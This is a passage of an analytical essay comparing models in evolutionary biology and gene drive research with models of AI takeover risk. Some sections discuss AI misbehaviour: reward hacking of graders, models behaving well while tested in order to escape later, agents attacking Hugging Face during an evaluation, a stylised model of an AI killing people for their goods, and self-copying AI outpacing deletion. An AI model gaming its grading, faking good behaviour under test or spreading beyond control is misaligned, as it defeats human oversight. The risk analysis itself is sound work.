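Grafen himself helped revise the theory. In *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps*, Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen (2018) accept that honest signals can have almost no cost. They still treat costly handicaps and low-cost signals as parts of one theory, because both stay honest when faking costs too much.

Their model begins with a trait that already varies with quality for some other reason. For instance, a stronger bird might fly best with a slightly longer tail. Once females use tail length to judge males, each male gains by growing a tail longer than his best length for flying. How much males exaggerate depends on how steeply the best flying length rises with quality. If it rises steeply, a weak male could pass as strong only by growing a tail far too long for him to fly well, so strong males hardly need to exaggerate. If it rises gently,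 a weak male could pass as strong with a tail only slightly too long for flying, so strong males must grow much longer tails to stand out. With the model's other two numbers set to 1, the best males approach the following values.

| Rise in best flying length per unit of quality | Extra length beyond the best for flying | Fitness lost through the extra length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 86% |
| 1 | 1 | 39% |
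| 2 | 0.5 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 2% |

Signals are equally honest in every row, so the amount a male wastes on his signal is a poor guide to his honesty. The critics therefore seem to be right to reject the claim that signals are honest because they are wasteful, and a model by one of the principle's best-known defenders supports them. Biernaskie and colleagues do show that extravagant signals can still evolve, and they explain when to expect them.

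The rest of the dispute is largely about what to call the theory. *Why Are No Animal Communication Systems Simple Languages?* (2021) still relies on the handicap principle, but uses it to mean that lying costs more than honest signalling. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, complain that some biologists changed the definition to fit Grafen's model while keeping the old name, and prefer to speak of trade-offs. Fromhage and Henshaw (2022), in *The balance model of honest sexual signaling*, also prefer to describe costly signals as balanced investments in mating and survival, which is how the males with 10 and 6 units behave.

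The name "handicap principle" affected what researchers measured. Many tested the principle by measuring how much energy a display uses, although Grafen's equations don't predict a display's total cost. A proper test would compare what a slightly larger display costs strong and weak males, and what each gains from it. Penn and Számadó report that very few studies have tried to test Grafen's model.

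Repeated modelling found the mistakes. Theorists took three years to show that Zahavi's first argument failed, and in 1995, five years after Grafen's paper, Peter Hurd published a model in which honest signals cost nothing. But nearly thirty years passed after Grafen's paper before Penn and Számadó explained in detail that he had modelled a different hypothesis from Zahavi's. Putting the argument into mathematics had not prevented the confusion and may have prolonged it. Grafen's equations described the cost of a little more advertising, but the text around them described waste, and most readers relied on the text. Penn and Számadó also blame endorsements by famous biologists and the faulty inference that Grafen's model was a handicap model because, like handicap models, it used costs to explain honesty.

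### Models offered to Cowen

The power-seeking theorems have gone through several rounds of criticism and repair since 2021, far more than the models that people offered in reply to Cowen.

One reply, on the forum LessWrong, put a superintelligent AI into a standard economic model of a market. Everyone starts with some goods and trades at prices that balance supply and demand. Nobody produces anything, and everyone always wants more of every good. Before trading begins, the AI can kill everyone else and take their goods, without loss or risk to itself. The theorem is that there is always an equilibrium in which it does so, and that no other equilibrium is better for the AI. The proof is short, since an AI that already owns everything can't gain by trading.

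The writer admitted that adding this option felt almost like cheating. The model does not address whether an AI could kill everyone, and it assumes the AI cares only about its own goods. Kovarik and colleagues' complaint about models with an action labelled "harm" applies here too. The model was meant to make sceptics say which assumption they reject, and one reader named a doubtful one. Living people can produce things, so an AI might gain more by trading with them than by robbing them.

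That objection changes the result. Suppose people own goods worth 40, and the AI could gain 5 a year by trading with them. If it values each year's goods at 0.9 times the previous year's, endless trade is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50, so the AI does better by trading than by killing them and taking the 40. If it could gain only 3 a year, trade would be worth 30 and the original result would return. The conclusion therefore depends on leaving out production, which had looked like a logistical assumption. The exchange doesn't seem to have led to a second version of the model.

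Another reply pointed to MTAIR (Modeling Transformative AI Risks), a project that began before Cowen's challenge and maps the argument as a network of linked probabilities. Its users estimate the chances that developers build AI systems that can plan strategically, that such systems have the wrong goals, that they then cause damage, and that nobody can undo it. As in Carlsmith's report, they make each estimate assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Separate technical models can supply some of the early estimates, such as when capable systems will arrive, but the later ones come mostly from expert judgement.

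A defender of MTAIR compared it to the Covid models that Cowen had praised, which combined equations for the spread of infection with guesses about how the public would behave. Nobody has an equation for whether China will attack Taiwan, so analysts ask experts and run war games. A critic answered that Cowen would want a model of the step that MTAIR leaves to judgement, one that includes the incentives of AI companies, regulators, thieves and the AIs themselves. That seems a fair reading of Cowen's request. Like Carlsmith's multiplication, a network of probabilities can show where two people disagree, but it does not explain why an AI with the wrong goals would cause a catastrophe.

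Economists have mostly asked how to respond to the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP to avoid a roughly 0.3 percent risk of death. In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk. His baseline assumes that AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone at the end of a ten-year period, that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He values a life at $10 million, as US agencies commonly do. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year, or 8.3 percent if the initial risk is 0.5 percent.

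The size of the risk and the effect of spending are guesses, and Jones varies them widely. Because he states every input, readers can check the arithmetic, which seems wrong in the March 2025 version. One year's GDP is about $85,000 per person. Jones assumes that spending all of it lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 at $10 million a life. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and lowers the risk by about a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000.

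The problem appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones's formula gives 15.8 and 8.3 percent when spending is counted in ten-year periods but the value of life is counted in single years of consumption. This makes safety look ten times as valuable as it should. With matching units, the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero. Spending on safety could still be worthwhile. If 1 percent of a year's GDP were enough to remove half of the removable risk, $850 per person would buy a benefit worth $25,000. The answer depends mainly on how effective the spending is, which nobody has good data on.

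Jones's model does build on earlier ones. He adapted it from a model of Covid deaths that he published with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow in 2020. In 2024 he had studied how much risk people should accept in return for faster growth. But all of these models take the chance of catastrophe as an input, so further work on them won't show whether the verbal argument for a catastrophe is sound.

### The AI 2027 forecast

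The quickest correction so far was to a forecast. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how AI might overtake people within a few years. Eli Lifland and others published an accompanying model that estimated when AI would become a superhuman coder. One version extrapolated METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, and gave substantial weight to each doubling of the horizon taking about 10 percent less time than the one before.

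In June a physicist who blogs as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One objection was that the starting point hardly matters on the accelerating curve. Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months and coding requires a horizon about a thousand times today's, or ten doublings. The table shows what would happen if today's horizon were much shorter than it is.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Time if doublings speed up | Time if doublings stay at 4.5 months |
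|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 10 | 29 months | 45 months |
| A thousand times shorter | 20 | 40 months | 90 months |
| A million times shorter | 30 | 43 months | 135 months |

On the accelerating curve, an AI that could only do tasks lasting a thousandth of a second would become a superhuman coder little more than a year later than one that could do 15-minute tasks. The forecast therefore depended mostly on the assumed acceleration and hardly at all on METR's measurements. Titotal also argued that the model fitted past progress badly when run backwards, and found places where the code did not match the written description.

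Lifland accepted several of these criticisms and revised the model, but he defended the acceleration. An AI that could do every task a person can do, however long, would have an unlimited horizon, so he thought the horizon's growth would have to speed up at some point. At the end of 2025 the group released a new model that predicted full automation of coding about three or more years later than before, mainly because they expected AI to speed up research less. The later date isn't necessarily more accurate, since METR's horizon now doubles every 3.6 months.

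Titotal's critique of the forecast took less than three months, while comparable criticism of the handicap principle took years. The forecasters had published their code and wanted criticism. They had also predicted a quantity that METR keeps measuring, so both sides could compare their predicted curve with data. A critic of the LessWrong model can examine its logic just as easily but has no record of past takeovers to compare it with.

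### Machine-checked proofs

Checking logic became much easier in 2026. In October OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. The Xena Project, which encourages mathematicians to write proofs that computers can check, reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that about 45 percent of the papers came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. A theorist with a model of AI risk can now ask an AI to prove the result, look for a counterexample, or drop one assumption at a time to see which ones the result depends on.

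This would have helped with the handicap principle. To prove in Lean that honest signals are costly, Grafen would have had to list the assumption that the worst males incur no cost, and an AI could have tried the proof without it. Honest signals that have no cost might then have been found in an afternoon instead of five years later. But Lean checks only the proof, so it would not have tested an author's claim that the proof vindicated Zahavi. It also would not have flagged Jones's algebra unless someone had specified which numbers stood for years and which for decades.

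AI systems are still poor at judging which research is worth doing. In August 2026 Baig, Joren and Benton published *TASTE*, a test with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model chose the same proposal as the experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. Random guessing would score 50 percent on average, but with only 92 pairs it would fairly often be off by five points, so the best model's lead over guessing is not large. Sarah Wang reran the test in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). Two newer models scored close to chance and one scored below it.

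The experts' choices are an imperfect standard, and a model that disagrees with them could occasionally be right. Still, models have become far better at mathematics without getting better at this test. AI may soon produce thousands of correct theorems about power-seeking, and people would still have to decide which describe something real. With so many theorems to read, misreadings like that of Grafen's model could become more common.

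### How much time there is

Some researchers expect to have very little time for this kind of correction. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Forbes Australia reports that he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that they are learning to exploit the grading.

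Three years would have been enough to show that Zahavi's first argument failed, and more than enough for titotal's critique. Discovering free honest signals would have taken longer, at least at the pace of the 1990s, and so would clearing up the confusion over Grafen's model. AI can speed up the mathematics, but people still need time to read a result, argue about what it means and change their minds.

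In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, because companies and governments adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. That would give people many chances to notice and fix problems. Rapid progress in AI capabilities doesn't refute this, since their argument is about adoption. But an AI doesn't need to be widely adopted to cause trouble. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were taking part in a company's own evaluation.

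If Christiano might be right, the harm an error does matters as much as the time needed to find it. Biologists' mistakes about handicaps wasted research, but later authors could correct the textbooks. If a company relies on a mistaken argument that its AI is safe, and people lose control of the AI as a result, finding the mistake afterwards won't help. Jones mentions related work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who show that when a new technology's harms are irreversible, it can be best to delay adopting it.

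Delay can also do permanent harm. If AI would soon cure a disease, an extra year of caution would mean the deaths of people the cure could have saved. Jones found in his 2024 model that when AI lowers death rates, people may reasonably accept fairly large risks to get it. But extinction would be a greater loss than the deaths from a year's delay, because it would also end the research that might have saved everyone later. This gives modellers a reason to start with the arguments a company would use to justify going ahead, because if those arguments are wrong, there may be nobody left to correct them.

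## Models of gene drives made before any release

To catch a mistake of this kind in time, researchers have to model an AI system before anyone has built it. Biologists also model things that don't exist. Fisher (1930) wrote in the preface to *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* that no practical biologist would work out what would happen to organisms with three or more sexes, but that anyone who wants to understand why there are always two should. One disadvantage of a third sex is that fewer random meetings could produce offspring. If three equally common sexes all had to meet, only two in nine random trios would contain one of each, whereas half of random pairs in an ordinary species contain a male and a female.

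In *Modeling*, the philosopher Michael Weisberg (2016) distinguishes two questions that such models can answer. His main example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which coins on a chessboard stand for households of two racial groups. A household moves if fewer than 30 percent of its neighbours belong to its own group. Although everyone would accept a mixed neighbourhood, households usually end up with about 70 percent of their neighbours from their own group. One question is how a mixed city could possibly become segregated. To answer it, the model only has to end up segregated, as many real cities do. The other is what would happen if people had these preferences, which requires the mechanisms in the model to match those in the imagined city.

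Nobody can check a model of an unbuilt system against the system's behaviour, so its forecasts depend entirely on getting the mechanisms right. If they are right, the model can show what would follow, including outcomes people had thought impossible. It can't show that the mechanisms are right or that anyone will build the system.

*Representing Non-actual Targets* (Verreault-Julien 2022) argues that most models of this sort are about things that exist. Physicists study an imaginary perpetual motion machine to understand why no real machine can run forever. Fisher's three-sexed organisms fit this view, since he wanted to explain why animals have two sexes. Gene drives are a harder case, because the people who modelled them wanted to know what a drive that hadn't been built yet would do.

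### A gene that copies itself

Like the drivers in stalk-eyed flies, an engineered gene drive gets into more than half of its carriers' offspring. The most studied engineered drives contain a gene for an enzyme that cuts DNA at one particular sequence. The drive sits in the middle of that sequence on its own chromosome, so the enzyme can't cut there, but it cuts the matching chromosome from the other parent. The cell usually repairs the break using the intact chromosome as a template, which copies the drive into the cut chromosome.

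Suppose this copying works with probability e. A carrier with one copy passes the drive to half its offspring in the ordinary way and to a fraction e of the rest, or (1 + e)/2 altogether. If q is the drive's frequency now, the equation for natural drivers gives its frequency in the next generation as

q′ = q² + 2q(1 − q) × (1 + e)/2 = q + eq(1 − q).

When e is zero, the drive's frequency stays the same, as Hardy and Weinberg found for ordinary genes. When e is 0.9, a drive that starts at 1 percent reaches 12 percent after four generations, 58 percent after seven and 99 percent after ten, even though it doesn't help the animals that carry it.

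Theorists modelled gene drives long before anyone could build one. *How driving endonuclease genes can be used to combat pests* (Godfray, North and Burt, 2017) traces the idea of spreading altered chromosomes through mosquito populations to the 1960s, when W.D. Hamilton also published models in which genes that break Mendel's rule could shrink or wipe out a population. In 2003 Austin Burt proposed using self-copying genes of a kind that occurs naturally in single-celled organisms. *The population genetics of using homing endonuclease genes* (Deredec, Burt and Godfray, 2008) then modelled using them either to reduce pest numbers or to disable a gene that a disease needs for transmission.

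The first demonstrations came later. *Heritable strategies for controlling insect vectors of disease* describes how researchers put a self-copying gene from baker's yeast into fruit flies and malaria mosquitoes, where it knocked out a marker gene. The yeast gene spread through small caged populations of the mosquitoes over several generations. CRISPR, a DNA-cutting system from bacteria, then made drives much easier to build because engineers can choose where it cuts.

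### A drive that does harm

A drive can spread even if it harms its carriers. Godfray and colleagues consider one that disrupts a gene of which a single working copy is enough. Animals with one copy of the drive are then healthy, but those with two have their fitness reduced by a fraction s. If s is larger than e, the drive stops spreading at a frequency of

q = e/s.

For example, if animals with two copies of the drive leave no offspring (s = 1) and e is 0.9, the drive settles at a frequency of 90 percent. Animals with two copies then make up 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, of the population, so its average fitness falls by 81 percent.

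An 81 percent loss of fitness might not be enough to get rid of malaria mosquitoes. Deredec and colleagues could find only one good estimate of how fast they reproduce, from Nigeria in the early 1970s. It was that a female of the main African species produces about nine daughters when mosquitoes are rare. After an 81 percent loss she would still produce 1.7, so the population would survive. To eliminate the population, the drive would have to remove more than eight ninths of its fitness, which requires a copying rate of at least 94 percent. Engineers could instead release two drives that each remove 70 percent of the mosquitoes' fitness, which together would remove 91 percent.

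The effect also depends on when the drive kills. Suppose females lay 20,000 eggs in a pond with food for only 1,000 larvae. If the drive kills half the eggs, 10,000 larvae hatch and 1,000 still grow up. If it instead kills half the larvae that survive competition for food, only 500 become adults. Godfray and colleagues warn that this kind of ecology is often harder to measure than the genetics.

### Resistance

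Cells sometimes repair the cut by joining the ends instead of copying the drive. This usually changes the DNA slightly, so the enzyme no longer recognises the site and the allele is resistant to the drive. If the drive is harmful, selection favours the resistant allele over the drive.

Biologists had good evidence that resistance would stop a drive from completely taking over a wild population. Some articles suggested that drives might therefore fail to invade wild populations at all, or even that resistance could act as a safeguard in experiments. Noble, Adlam and colleagues tested this informal argument with a model in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive* (2018).

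Their model has three alleles: ordinary, drive and resistant. In an animal with one ordinary allele and one drive, the enzyme always cuts the ordinary allele, which becomes a drive with probability P and a resistant allele otherwise. Animals with a drive have fitness f, and all others have fitness 1. When the drive is rare, almost every copy is in an animal whose other allele is ordinary, so each copy leaves f(1 + P) copies in the next generation. The drive therefore spreads if

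f(1 + P) > 1.

Researchers had reported copying rates mostly between 0.37 and 0.99. Even at 0.37, a drive could reduce its carriers' fitness by 27 percent and still spread.

Resistance makes little difference at first because resistant alleles are rare. As they accumulate, the drive has fewer ordinary alleles to convert. If the ordinary allele's frequency is w, each drive leaves f(1 + Pw) copies, divided by the population's average fitness. If f is 0.9, P is 0.5, and the drive starts at 3 percent of a very large population, it rises to about 37 percent in 14 generations. By then 56 percent of the alleles are resistant and only 7 percent are ordinary, so the drive starts to decline. The informal argument was right that the drive wouldn't take over, but the drive could still get into more than half the animals before disappearing.

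A few escaped animals might die by chance before starting an invasion, so Noble and colleagues also simulated small populations. With the same values of f and P, releasing ten carriers into a population of 500 almost always led to an invasion. They then divided the 500 animals into five groups and released 15 carriers into one of them. When one animal moved between groups every two generations on average, the drive nearly always invaded at least one other group.

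The modelers tested several conditions that might have made the informal argument correct, including resistance that already exists in the wild. For the drive's average peak to stay below 10 percent, more than half of the alleles had to be resistant before the release. An earlier survey of wild flour beetles had found an average of about 10 percent. Large families made invasion slightly harder. Because a few pairs of mosquitoes can produce much of the next generation, chance matters more, and releasing seven mosquitoes was roughly equivalent to releasing one animal in the basic model. Inbreeding prevented an invasion only when it was very common.

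This correction resembles Taylor's correction of the argument about altruism. People had noticed that resistance eventually wins but had not calculated what happens in the meantime. Algebra was enough to show that a drive that won't take over can still spread, but concluding that existing drives would probably invade required copying rates from the laboratory. Noble and colleagues modelled drives that alter a population, so the result may not hold for drives meant to shrink one, which they noted might die out before reaching the next population.

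The US National Academies had tentatively endorsed contained field trials as one stage of testing gene drives. Before any drive had left the laboratory, Noble and colleagues used the finding to warn that a drive released in such a trial could cross national borders, even from an island that looked isolated. They recommended that researchers give priority to drives that exhaust themselves, and to ways of monitoring wild populations and removing engineered genes from them. They also advised laboratories near wild relatives of their animals to use built-in safeguards, such as splitting a drive into parts that can't spread alone. They thought self-spreading drives were best suited to purposes like preventing malaria, where the aim is to reach every population of the species.

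### Mosquitoes in cages

The World Health Organization advises researchers to test modified mosquitoes in steps, according to *Anti-CRISPR Anopheles mosquitoes inhibit gene drive spread under challenging behavioural conditions* (D'Amato, Taxiarchi and colleagues, 2024). Researchers first measure inheritance and fitness over a single generation, then release the mosquitoes into small cages, and may then move to large cages that imitate natural conditions.

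*The creation and selection of mutations resistant to a gene drive* (Hammond, Kyrou and colleagues, 2017) followed one drive in small cages of mosquitoes for 25 generations. The drive disrupted a gene that females need to reproduce, and carriers passed the drive to more than 99 percent of their offspring. Two cages each started with 600 mosquitoes, half of them carrying one copy of the drive. By the fourth generation, 72 to 77 percent of the mosquitoes had the drive, slightly more than an earlier model had predicted. The share peaked around the sixth generation and fell below 20 percent by the 25th. The earlier model had left out resistance at the site where the drive's enzyme cuts DNA.

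DNA from the cages showed a wide variety of mutations at the target site in the second generation. Ten generations later, four small mutations made up nearly all the alleles without the drive. Each added or removed three or six letters. Cells read a gene in groups of three letters, so a change of this kind may leave a working protein, while removing five letters garbles everything after the mutation. One of the four had arisen independently at least ten times in the same cage. Hammond and colleagues then examined 70 females from the 20th generation that still carried the drive, and all of them had a mutated allele alongside it. Nearly all of those that had mated produced healthy offspring, and about 51 percent of the offspring inherited the drive, close to the one half expected under Mendelian inheritance.

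Biologists had known about this kind of resistance since Burt's proposal, and Hammond and colleagues didn't expect the drive to last. Leaving this resistance out of the model caused little error over four generations but gave the wrong answer over 25. A simplification that works in a short test can therefore be unreliable for a longer forecast.

The next design targeted part of a gene called *doublesex* that is almost identical in all mosquitoes of the species, which suggests that most mutations there are harmful. Females with two copies of this drive develop partly as males and can't reproduce. The drive succeeded in small cages, and Hammond, Pollegioni and colleagues then tested it in cages about 300 times larger (*Gene-drive suppression of mosquito populations in large cages*, 2021). The larger cages gave the mosquitoes room to swarm, and generations overlapped as they do in nature. Earlier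 modified strains had done well in small cages but were bad at finding mates in larger ones.

Hammond and colleagues set up six populations and left two as controls. The drive started at about 12.5 percent of alleles in two others and at 25 percent in the last two. All four populations with the drive collapsed within 245 to 311 days, while the controls kept producing thousands of eggs. The researchers found three mutations at the target site, but all would have disrupted the gene, and none spread.

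Their computer model predicted the spread and collapse well, even when they used only measurements from small cages. It did less well on some details. The drive's frequency rose and fell every two weeks in all four cages, but not in the simulations. Hammond and colleagues suspect this happened because young and old adults rarely mated with each other. The controls' egg production also varied more than in the model. Half of the adults in the large cages died within 6 to 11 days, compared with about 20 days in small cages, so even a basic measurement like lifespan differed between the two kinds of cage.

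D'Amato and colleagues used a similar model to study a countermeasure, a second modified mosquito carrying a protein that blocks the drive's enzyme. In a medium-sized cage, the drive disappeared by day 180. In a large cage, the countermeasure prevented a collapse, but between 5 and 20 percent of the mosquitoes still carried the drive near the end. There was only one treated cage of each size, so the difference could be due to chance. A drive that survives at a low frequency could spread again if the protection failed.

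At the time of that paper, in February 2024, researchers had tested self-spreading CRISPR drives only in laboratories. The cage results supported the models' predictions about caged mosquitoes, but nobody had directly tested the prediction that a small release would invade wild populations. An accidental release would test it, but the effects might be impossible to undo.

### What AI researchers would need

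People who modelled gene drives had most of the advantages that modellers of AI risk lack. They could take Mendelian inheritance from earlier work and change one part of it. Only the drive was imaginary. The mosquitoes, their other genes and the repair of broken DNA already existed, so Verreault-Julien's point applies to much of a gene drive model. In a model of an AI takeover, the AI's goals, its abilities and how people would respond are all uncertain.

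Geneticists also knew which variables to track. In the simplest version of Noble and colleagues' model, the frequencies of the three alleles are enough to calculate their frequencies in the next generation. Modelling the large cages required more variables, such as the mosquitoes' ages, but earlier research on insect populations had shown how to include them. Nobody has a comparable list of variables for AI risk.

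Even when a number in a gene drive model is unknown, it is usually easy to measure. Researchers add a gene that makes carriers glow red, cross a mosquito that has one copy of the drive with an ordinary one, and count the red offspring. If 99 percent are red, (1 + e)/2 is 0.99 and e is 0.98. The closest equivalent for an AI might be its tendency to follow its grader. In OpenAI's o3, this tendency changed greatly during a single training run, so a modeller can't measure it once and assume it will be the same in next year's system.

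Probably the most important difference between gene drives and AI is that a gene drive can be tested in a cage. A caged mosquito is the same kind of animal as a wild one, so a caged population is a smaller version of the wild population. Tests on a less capable AI can't stand in for tests on a more capable one in the same way, because the danger comes from what only the more capable one could do. AI models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which mosquitoes don't do, and a model with the goal of escaping would have a reason to behave well until it was released.

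Neither mosquito cages nor isolated AI tests are perfectly safe. A few escaped mosquitoes could start an invasion, so biologists can work in places where the species couldn't survive or has no wild relatives. An AI company can test a model on computers with no internet connection, but this leaves out many of the opportunities that would make the model dangerous. Adding a connection makes the test more realistic but also riskier, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

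### Whether understanding the parts is enough

One explanation for the success of gene drive models is that scientists can trust a model of an unbuilt system if they already understand the system's parts. This would explain why Burt and Deredec could predict that a drive would spread before anyone had made one with CRISPR. It also fits Weisberg's account, in which a model needs the right mechanisms to answer a question about what would happen.

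But the cage experiments show that it is incomplete. Biologists understood the parts of the drive that failed in 2017 fairly well, but some of them behaved differently in combination. The enzyme was supposed to work only in the cells that make eggs and sperm, but it was also active elsewhere in the body, which reduced the fertility of females with one copy of the drive by about 90 percent. Mothers also left some of the enzyme in their eggs, where it cut the DNA too early and produced resistant alleles. As a result, sons who inherited the drive from their mothers passed it to only about 60 percent of their offspring, while males in the next generation who had inherited it from their fathers passed it to 97.5 percent. The copying rate, which the simplest equation treats as a fixed number, depended on which parent the drive came from.

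The explanation is also too demanding in one way, because theorists didn't need to know the copying rate in advance. They could treat it as a variable and calculate how large it had to be. They did need a reliable rule for how the parts combine. They could then measure the missing numbers in the laboratory and use cage experiments to find what they had left out.

Some parts of the argument about AI come fairly close to this standard, which is a reason to study them separately, as Kovarik and colleagues suggest. One is how an AI that copies itself would spread between computers. Suppose each copy makes two more every day, and defenders then find and delete a share x of the copies. The number of copies is multiplied by 3(1 − x) each day, so the AI dies out if defenders delete more than two thirds of them daily. The condition for the AI to spread, 3(1 − x) > 1, is much like the condition f(1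 + P) > 1. Researchers could measure the copying and deletion rates on a closed network and check whether the equation holds. The main weakness is that an AI might learn to hide and defenders might get better at finding it, whereas a gene drive can't change its tactics. The model also assumes that the AI tries to copy itself.

Chains of AI overseers also meet part of the standard, because researchers can measure single steps, predict from them how a whole chain will perform, and test that prediction on existing models. The researchers would still need evidence that the result holds for more capable systems, just as biologists need evidence that a result from a caged population holds in a village.

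The step from training to goals is much further from the standard. A theorist can use h for the chance that a new system will seek power, and ask how small h would have to be. If companies release 20 such systems and the risks are independent, keeping the chance of at least one power-seeking system below 1 percent requires h to be below about 0.05 percent. A company can use this result to work out how much evidence it would need. But systems trained in similar ways may well share the same faults, so the risks probably aren't independent. Geneticists could also find e by counting red mosquitoes, but nobody has a comparable way to find h for a system that doesn't exist yet.
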